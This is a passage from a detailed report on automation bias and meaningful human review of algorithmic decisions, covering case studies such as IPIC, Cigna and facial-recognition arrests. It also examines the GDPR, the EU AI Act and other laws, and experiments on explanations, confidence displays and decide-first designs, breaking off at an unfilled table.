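The Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's defence that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The department adds that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next and doesn't recommend, for example, whether to grant somebody bail. The Commissioner accepted this description, but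 he was ruling on whether the department could withhold parts of its documents. He didn't test how caseworkers behave or whether the tool complies with data protection law.

Privacy International argued in 2024 that targets and backlogs push officials to approve recommendations without thinking. Both sides may be right about targets, because a caseworker with no quota for accepting recommendations can still have a quota for finished cases, and accepting may be the quickest way to finish one.

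A little evidence comes from actual files. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm searched its clients' records, says in a statement published by Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, including for people in detention. This confirms that caseworkers use the option the manual gives them, but it doesn't show that they failed to read the file first.

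A related tool recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. Caseworkers could reject its recommendation, but the tool also calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag. The complaint says caseworkers' only part in the score was typing in the information. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there wasn't enough evidence that it saved work. Privacy International points to a May 2024 letter that still mentions an automated recommendation in one person's case.

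No published figures show how many IPIC recommendations caseworkers accept or how many are wrong. The documents establish that caseworkers have to explain more when they reject a recommendation than when they accept one, but none identifies anyone whom the Home Office wrongly detained or removed as a result. In the American arrests, the victims are known, but there is very little documentation of how officers usually treat a match.

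### Different causes behind similar mistakes

From the outside, all of these cases look like officials who did what the computer told them. The reasons were different, and so is the likely benefit of a more attentive official:

| Case | What stood in the way of a correction | Would closer attention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | No reason given for the score, and a harsh repayment rule | In part, but it wouldn't have softened the rule |
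| Robodebt | Usually no reviewer, and managers who ignored warnings | Hardly, without power to refuse the debt |
| Facial-recognition arrests | Trust in the match, sometimes backed by superiors | Yes, a simple check would have cleared several people |
| Cigna | About a second per claim | Only with time to read the file |
| UnitedHealth | An alleged target for agreeing with the prediction | Little, while the target applied |
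| Home Office | Reasons required only for disagreement | Unknown |

Trust in the technology best explains the Reno case, where Jager kept believing the match after he had seen the licence. It explains the UnitedHealth case poorly because, if the reports about targets are accurate, staff there could have followed nH Predict without trusting it at all. Training people to be more sceptical might have prevented the arrest in Reno, but under such targets it would have made UnitedHealth's employees more aware of what they were doing without changing their decisions.

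The causes can also make each other worse. A Dutch official who couldn't see why the model had flagged a family needed more time to check whether the warning was justified, so the missing information would have added to any shortage of time.

Most of these organisations could truthfully say that a person made the decision. At Cigna it was a doctor, and in Fargo it was a detective and then a judge who approved the warrant. Rotterdam and ICE defended their tools in the same way. Whether this is a good defence depends on details such as the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each case. Outsiders rarely learn such details without a lawsuit or a long dispute over documents.

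### How far case reports can be trusted

Reporters and lawyers look for failures, so they record very few cases in which an official caught an error. West Fargo's decision not to act on the Lipps match is public only because Fargo acted on it. If other departments regularly dismiss bad matches, the public is unlikely to hear about it, because no innocent person is arrested and nobody has a reason to sue.

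The known cases can't be turned into a rate either. In June 2026 Common Dreams counted at least 15 wrongful arrests, and in September an expert quoted by Attack of the Fanboy put the number at 16 or more. In 2023 the head of Clearview AI, whose software found the match for Lipps, told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with it. Dividing the arrests by the searches would give a tiny figure that isn't a real rate of wrongful arrests, because most searches don't lead to an arrest and the arrests involve several companies' software.

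The count of wrongful arrests is almost certainly too low as well. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, so defendants may never learn there was a match to challenge. Some innocent people also plead guilty to get out of jail, and their cases then count as successes for the software.

Hindsight makes the officials look worse than they may have been. The 300 miles between Dillon's home and the crime seem like an obvious warning to anyone who knows he was innocent. But detectives also arrest people who live far from the crime and turn out to be guilty, and nobody remembers the distance in those cases. A fair test of whether a detective was careless would compare his case with others in which the evidence was just as weak but the match was correct.

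Police departments could make that comparison themselves. They would need to record every search, including unsuccessful ones, and have someone who doesn't know the outcome review a random sample of the matches that detectives acted on. The reviewer could note whether each file contained independent evidence before the arrest. This would show how often detectives rely on a match alone, including when they arrest the right person.

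## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Rotterdam, the British Home Office and the US immigration authorities all answered criticism of their software by saying that a person made or reviewed the decision. How far that helps them in law depends first on what counts as a human decision, because some legal protections apply only when no person has decided. It also depends on what an organisation must do to make human review work. Data protection law and the older court rulings mostly deal with the first question. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the second in more detail than any other law discussed here.

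### Token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

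Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of that word and warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". On their reading, a welfare office could not escape the article by paying someone to approve every recommendation without examining it. They said that review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

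Cigna's doctors would have failed this test had it applied to them. They had the authority and the competence, but they could not have considered all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds. A harder case is a judge who sees a high score, then reads the whole file and gives too much weight to whatever fits the score. She meets every condition in the guidelines, but the score may still have determined the result.

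Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human actually made a decision. If a court accepts that an official's three-minute review was real, the claimant loses the protection of Article 22 entirely and has only the ordinary routes of appeal. Article 22 therefore gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer, but little reason to make the review better than the minimum a court would accept.

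### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice considered more than who formally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

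The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

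As Laux and Ruschemeier read the SCHUFA ruling, it can apply even if the bank employee had real power to decide differently. The 2018 guidelines concentrate on the reviewer's authority and diligence, but after SCHUFA, the score's practical influence matters too.

The court didn't say how much influence is enough. A high refusal rate alone can't prove influence, since the bank might have refused the same people without the score. Utah's judges disregarded 72% of recommendations to release a defendant, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on that advice. The argument would be easier to make about ICE officers, who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, if EU law applied to them.

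The ruling applies less clearly to a score that only selects people for an investigation. In Rotterdam, the score largely determined whom the city questioned, and a consultant made a separate decision about the benefit. A claimant would have to show that the investigation itself affected her as seriously as a legal decision would. Five months of questions about her bank account might be enough, but SCHUFA doesn't resolve this because it concerned a contract and two separate companies.

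### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

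The Act has made the regulator's warning against token review part of the statute. But it also makes automated decisions easier to justify. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22, unless the decision relies on specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. In return, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

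The Information Commissioner's Office described human involvement more concretely in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. It said reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation instead of routinely applying it. They should consider all the available information, including factors the software left out, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

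Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool have to give reasons only when they reject its recommendation. If a migrant claims that nobody weighed a recommendation the caseworker accepted, the department may have no record to show otherwise, and the migrant has no proof either.

In the British system for benefit advances, officials never see the model's risk rating, so their involvement in a refusal is about as meaningful as a designer could make it. The refusal therefore probably doesn't count as solely automated, but this also means the claimant probably has none of the rights that come with an automated decision, including the right to be told about it.

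### The rule against fettering discretion

Long before officials used computers, English judges had a rule that a public authority with discretion must not "fetter" it, meaning that the authority can't bind itself in advance or hand the choice to somebody else. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that an official who follows a computer's prompt without reflection could break this rule.

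In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission for such land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed his refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A caseworker who refuses every claim that a tool flags is in much the same position.

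In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, a 1970 case about industrial grants, the House of Lords accepted that officials may follow a general policy if they remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Agreeing with a tool in 95% of cases is therefore not unlawful in itself. A claimant would have to show that the official's mind was closed.

Kazim and Tomlinson suggest several other grounds on which a court could quash a decision:

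- An official who relies only on the score may have ignored a relevant consideration, such as a letter explaining a bank transfer.
- An official who uses a score for a purpose it wasn't built for may have taken an irrelevant consideration into account. An example would be stopping a benefit on the strength of a score that only predicts whether an investigation would be worthwhile.
- An official who doesn't look beyond the recommendation may have breached the duty of inquiry, which requires reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts.

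Unlike Article 22, these grounds apply whether or not the decision was solely automated. They also don't require a claimant to prove that automation bias caused the official's error. A court can find that an official never opened a relevant letter, and it need not decide whether the cause was automation bias or a long queue. But no court had applied these principles to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023. The principles also bind public bodies rather than private insurers or employers, and a claimant who wins usually gets a fresh decision, which may come out the same way.

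### State v. Loomis

*State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on a risk score, leaves even more to the judge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing from a police officer. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

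Loomis argued that the judge's use of the score at sentencing violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret, that it described groups instead of him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check most of the information that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

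The court barred judges from using the risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender could safely remain in the community. Judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry a written warning that, among other things, the formula is secret, the score relies on group data, and some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.

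The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but the 1975 bail study suggests that people are bad at identifying what influenced them. A judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find something else in the file that supports a severe sentence, so requiring other reasons doesn't ensure that those reasons determined the sentence.

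A written warning is not a strong safeguard either. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The court in *Loomis* would have protected defendants better by requiring judges to form a provisional view before they saw the score, although it had no evidence about whether that would work.

### A review with criteria

The EU Court of Justice took a stricter view of human review in *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on air passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking records to a police unit in each country. The unit automatically compares the records with databases and preset criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. An official must review every match by hand before the unit passes it on.

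The court upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly, and it set requirements for the human review. Member states must lay down clear and precise rules for the officials who carry out the review. Those rules must include objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in a serious crime, and whether the automated comparison discriminated. Officials must keep records so that others can check whether the process was lawful. If the review gives no reasonable grounds for suspicion, the unit may not pass on the match.

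The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. They worried that an official might not be able to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the review ineffective and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result in court. Dutch officials who got a fraud score without reasons had the same difficulty.

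One figure in the judgment helps explain the emphasis on review. In 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison had flagged were wrong matches. Take 600 matches, of which 500 are wrong. Even the mediocre reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct results, would clear 300 innocent people and lose four correct matches. With a tool that was wrong in only 5% of cases, the same reviewer made things worse. The case for a legal duty to review is therefore much stronger for this kind of screening than for an accurate tool. (The five-in-six figure comes from the officials' own reviews, so it can't include wrong matches that they failed to recognise.)

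### Automation bias in the AI Act

The AI Act extends the idea of effective review to the systems Annex III lists as "high-risk", including many used in recruitment, public benefits, policing, asylum and courts. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. An agency that builds its own tool can be both.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible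 tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find no explanation in the drafting history of why it names only this one. The European Parliament had warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement and lose the chance to practise their skills, which was Bainbridge's concern about plant operators. The final text does not include that passage.

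Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

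This division is awkward because most of the known causes of over-reliance arise where people use the system. The table matches some of them to the closest duty in the Act:

| Cause of over-reliance | Who controls it | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| A display that makes every score look certain | Provider | Design for effective oversight |
| Staff who don't know when the tool fails | Both | Provider's information, deployer's training |
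| Two minutes per file | Deployer | "Necessary support" |
| A manager who penalises overrides | Deployer | "Authority" |
| Skills that fade after years of approving | Deployer | "Competence" |

The last three entries depend on reading single words broadly. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, which an agency could cite to defend a heavy caseload.

### Is awareness enough?

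Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the duty to enable awareness as too weak, and fear that providers will treat it as a duty to notify. A provider could then do no more than add a sentence about automation bias to the manual. The experiments give good reason to doubt that this would help. Recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study had an on-screen warning that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices.

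A provider could also warn staff too much. A system that constantly displays warnings about its results would make staff more aware of its limits, but it would also encourage them to reject good advice. Suppose that, in the 1,000-case example, such warnings lead the reviewer to catch 80% of errors instead of 60%, but also to reject 6% of correct recommendations instead of 4%. She would catch ten more errors but introduce nineteen more. The provider would have a better argument that it complied with the Act, while the agency and its claimants would be left with nine more wrong decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as power doesn't shift to machines. That choice is defensible, but the people affected by those mistakes might disagree with it.

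Enforcement would be difficult too. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a regulator would need solid proof. Awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad decision doesn't establish a bias, and re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. An expert could examine the instructions that staff received and the time stamps on their decisions.

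It may also be unclear what the right decision would have been. One example is a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. A reviewer might still approve the list because inviting one more woman would have removed the gap. That approval could reflect automation bias or a reasonable judgement about a small number. Which it is can't be determined from the provider's target, because the reviewer has to apply discrimination law, which judges usually interpret in context and not by a fixed percentage.

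The best reply to the criticism is that the sentence about awareness must be read with Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this word would be meaningless if the measures had no effect on the overseers' thinking. They also read Article 26 together with Article 14 and conclude that a deployer's training and support must address automation bias as far as the deployer controls its causes. On this view, a benefits office couldn't rely on the warning in the manual while giving its staff two minutes per file.

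They would add substance through harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. These could require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI, which would also cover algorithm aversion and other biases. A standard might contain a checklist of causes and remedies, or require an organisation to test its own reviewers, though they expect regulators to find universal testing too expensive.

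This reading is plausible, and it suits the purpose of the Act better than a duty to print a warning. But the material discussed here includes no court decision confirming it, and standards can only be as good as the research they refer to. Laux and Ruschemeier turned to standards partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers amended it a year later but did not change the sentence about automation bias.

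Providers may also be able to avoid Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment that a human has already completed "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make such a system influential even if the provider didn't intend it to be, and that no authority checks the provider's decision in advance. However, the same article treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk, which would normally include a tool that scores individual claimants.

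Meeting the AI Act's requirements doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities have suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, arguing that a well-trained and fully informed official may still draw so strongly on a score that the SCHUFA ruling applies.

### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act prescribes a specific form of review for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

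The word "separately" matters because it affects how many errors the second reviewer catches. Suppose a system produces 50 wrong matches and each reviewer would miss 40% of them. One reviewer alone would miss 20. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%, or eight matches. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, all 20 get through. In Skitka's experiment, pairs who monitored the simulator together caught no more wrong instructions than people working alone. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake, because both see a face that the software selected for its likeness.

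The requirement also has a large exception, because EU or national law can set it aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. The requirement doesn't apply to a system that only confirms that a traveller is the person in her passport, because that isn't remote identification.

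Police have other duties when they search recorded images for a suspect. Article 26 forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They must document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. They generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, unless the search is for the initial identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. A search like the one that led Fargo police to Angela Lipps might well fall within that exception. The suspect's main protection would then be the ban on relying solely on the match, and a prosecutor could argue that a detective who compared the two photographs had not relied solely on the match.

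### The right to an explanation

A reviewer's explanation matters to the person affected as well as to a regulator. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

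This right still applies when a human reviews the case, unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR. An official who refuses a benefit after looking at a score would have to tell the claimant what part the score played. In Rotterdam, people couldn't find out whether the algorithm had flagged them, so this right would have helped them considerably, provided that the invitation to an interview counted as a decision.

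An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR's. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment about a phone company that had refused a customer a cheap contract, the EU Court of Justice had already given the GDPR right some force by holding that people must be able to understand which of their data an automated decision used and how. The court said that a complicated formula isn't enough, but that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be.

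The consumer organisation BEUC similarly insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. A letter saying that "an AI system supported the assessment" would describe the system's role without helping anyone do that. The official also has to know why the score was high and how much it influenced her. Without knowing both, she may give an explanation that is sincere but wrong.

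### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the duties for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

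The delay covers Articles 14 and 26, which contain the rule on automation bias and the duty to assign competent reviewers. It doesn't clearly cover the right to an explanation in Article 86. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 except where it set a specific one. Article 113, as shown on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page, defers only certain sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to apply already. But the EU also deferred the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Until then, deployers also have no duty under Article 26 to tell people about the system, and people who don't know about it are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

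Older systems may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the new date can keep supplying the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. An agency that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has a reason to keep an old tool, even if its staff could oversee a different one better.

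The amendment also affects reviewers by weakening one of the few training duties that already apply. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

The other change could help, because it allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. An office needs such data to check whether its staff accept fraud warnings more readily when the warnings concern migrant families. The amendment recognises that bias can result from a deployer's own actions, so it arguably permits this check, but it doesn't require it.

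### Canada and the American states

Canada's federal government bases its requirements on how much a decision could affect the person rather than on how automated it is. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Departments complete an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels. The lowest level is for decisions whose effects are easy to reverse, and the highest is for those with irreversible effects. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

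The directive still applies when a human decides, so it avoids the incentive that European rules create to add a token reviewer to escape them. Departments must also test their systems, train staff to oversee them and tell people how to challenge a decision. But the directive is an instruction to government departments and doesn't bind provinces or private companies. It also rests on the assumption that having a human make the final decision gives more protection where the stakes are high, which Green criticises in oversight policies generally.

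Several US states have written rules for particular industries. They wrote the health insurance rules in direct response to cases like those against Cigna and UnitedHealth. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must decide, and any tool that contributes must use the patient's own medical history, not just group data. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

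State insurance rules generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people at issue in the UnitedHealth case. The federal Medicare agency told insurers offering these plans in February 2024 that they can't end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay. If UnitedHealth did set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, as STAT reported, having a nurse or doctor formally make the decision wouldn't obviously satisfy that rule.

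Employment rules vary more. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination and has required them to tell workers about its use, but it doesn't require a human reviewer. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, for example as giving the tool's output more weight than any other criterion. An employer can therefore conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, a claim that people outside the company can't easily check.

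California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of real human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. A business can avoid the rules only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses that output alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A regulator could test all three conditions with training records, case logs and interviews.

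A reviewer could meet these definitions and still accept most of the tool's errors. California's definition and the European guidelines can be used to identify a doctor who signs fifty denials a minute, but not a careful official who reads everything and is usually persuaded by the score. Identifying her would mean counting how many wrong recommendations she accepts, which none of these definitions requires.

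## Tests of changes to the interface and to training

Researchers have tried to help people catch more wrong recommendations by changing what the screen shows, asking users for their own view first, and teaching them how a tool fails. Tests of each remedy need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because making people more suspicious of every recommendation would reduce the first and increase the second.

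### Explanations

In theory, an official who sees the reasons for a recommendation can spot a wrong recommendation by its bad reasons. Early experiments seemed to support this, since people who saw explanations decided more accurately. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their accuracy, even an explanation they never thought about.

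Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for a fairer test, using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as humans. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the AI highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. Others answered logic questions from a law school admission test and saw short written explanations.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as explanations reached 88%. These explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the extra correct answers and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. The law questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, explanations helped a little when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most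 people could see those errors anyway.

Some participants used the highlights to skim. This saved time, but it could mislead them when a review opened with praise and ended in disappointment. A caseworker who reads only the passages a tool marks in a file runs the same risk.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do reduce over-reliance under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, online participants looked for the exit of a maze with an AI that suggested the wrong exit a fifth of the time. For some participants, the AI also drew its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The drawing made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest (50 × 50) maze, because following a line was much easier than finding the way alone. Describing the same route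 as a list of turns was no better than giving no explanation.

Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. They had a way to check the suggestions, which people in the bail experiment did not.

Explanations in office work rarely make an error as easy to see as a line drawn through the wall of a maze. A fraud score can be wrong even when every reason given for it is true. For example, a claimant may have received a large deposit, as the explanation states, but for an innocent reason. Checking the explanation would confirm the deposit without revealing the error.

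The results for professionals are mostly discouraging. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In another, participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none of four kinds of explanation made them significantly better at detecting wrong advice.

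In an experiment with 220 psychiatrists, the simplest explanations misled them most. This seems to contradict the maze study, where simple explanations worked best, and Romeo and Conti describe a tension between simplicity and detail. But simple explanations should help only when they are easy to check, like a line on a maze, and not when they are simple because they omit what the reader would need to check them.

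In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. Explanations had no effect on the officers' trust. An official may also distrust a tool for reasons that no explanation of a single output can address, as suggested by the title of *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study with retired police officers and lay people.

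Two newer experiments tested explanations with a narrower purpose. One of them, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports that explanations about fairness made parole decisions fairer. Participants took part online, and the researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the explanations to control the bias. They acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems.

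*Adjust for Trust* instead uses persuasive explanations to reduce under-reliance. Users rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and supporting text written by the language model GPT-4o appears only if the rating is 4 or lower. Users then have to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. This makes sense if low trust usually leads people to reject good advice. But an official may distrust the tool because she has noticed an error, and a fluent defence of the recommendation could persuade her to accept it anyway.

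### Confidence levels

Officials can use a tool's confidence figures to choose which recommendations to check. Suppose a tool gives 900 of 1,000 recommendations a high confidence figure, and 18 of those are wrong. It gives the other 100 a low figure, and 32 of those are wrong. At 12 minutes each, checking only the low-confidence recommendations would take 20 hours, compared with 200 hours for all of them. This could uncover 32 of the 50 errors but would miss the 18 in the high-confidence group.

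In an encouraging experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Nobody saw an answer without a confidence figure, so we can't tell how much the figure contributed. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which helped them discover when to trust the AI, but caseworkers rarely get this feedback. About a quarter of the participants who mentioned using the confidence figure tended to accept answers when it was above a personal cut-off, usually of 80% or more.

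Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested an AI that stated its confidence only when it was unsure. People who saw these statements along with an explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw the explanation alone.

The wording of an AI's confidence message can also confuse people. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, includes a message that the AI "has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty". A reader could take this as weak support for "false" or as a hint that the claim is probably true. An official who gets such a message about a benefit claim needs to know how often the tool is right when it reports that level of certainty.

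### Deciding before seeing the advice

Forming a view before seeing the score should weaken anchoring, and several experiments have tested versions of this idea.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a defendant's guilt from testimonies. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its advice came closer to what the testimonies indicated than people who judged afterwards. This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but weaker evidence that judging first protects the final decision, because the better judgements came from people who hadn't yet seen any advice. In one experiment, correct advice seemed to help people who saw it before judging, but the difference wasn't significant in a second, larger experiment.

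Romeo and Conti describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), in which 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists sometimes saw an AI's diagnosis before making their own and sometimes after. Seeing it first improved the doctors' accuracy, but the AI's wrong diagnoses also influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own opinion when the AI disagreed, and could come to trust it too much later when it agreed.

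Deciding first therefore probably reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Under-reliance was high in the bail experiment, where participants all predicted first and then mostly kept their answers when a more accurate program disagreed.

Asking for a first judgement should add little time if the official was going to read the whole file anyway, but she also needs enough time for the final decision. In a study by Cao and colleagues (2023), people with less time for the final decision moved closer to the AI's suggestion, while more time with the problem beforehand encouraged them to trust themselves. An office that asks for a first judgement and then allows ten seconds to confirm it may lose much of the benefit.

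### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make users think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. In 75% of cases, the AI was right about which ingredient to remove.

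There were three forcing designs. Participants had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The researchers found no significant differences between these designs and so reported them together:

| Share who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
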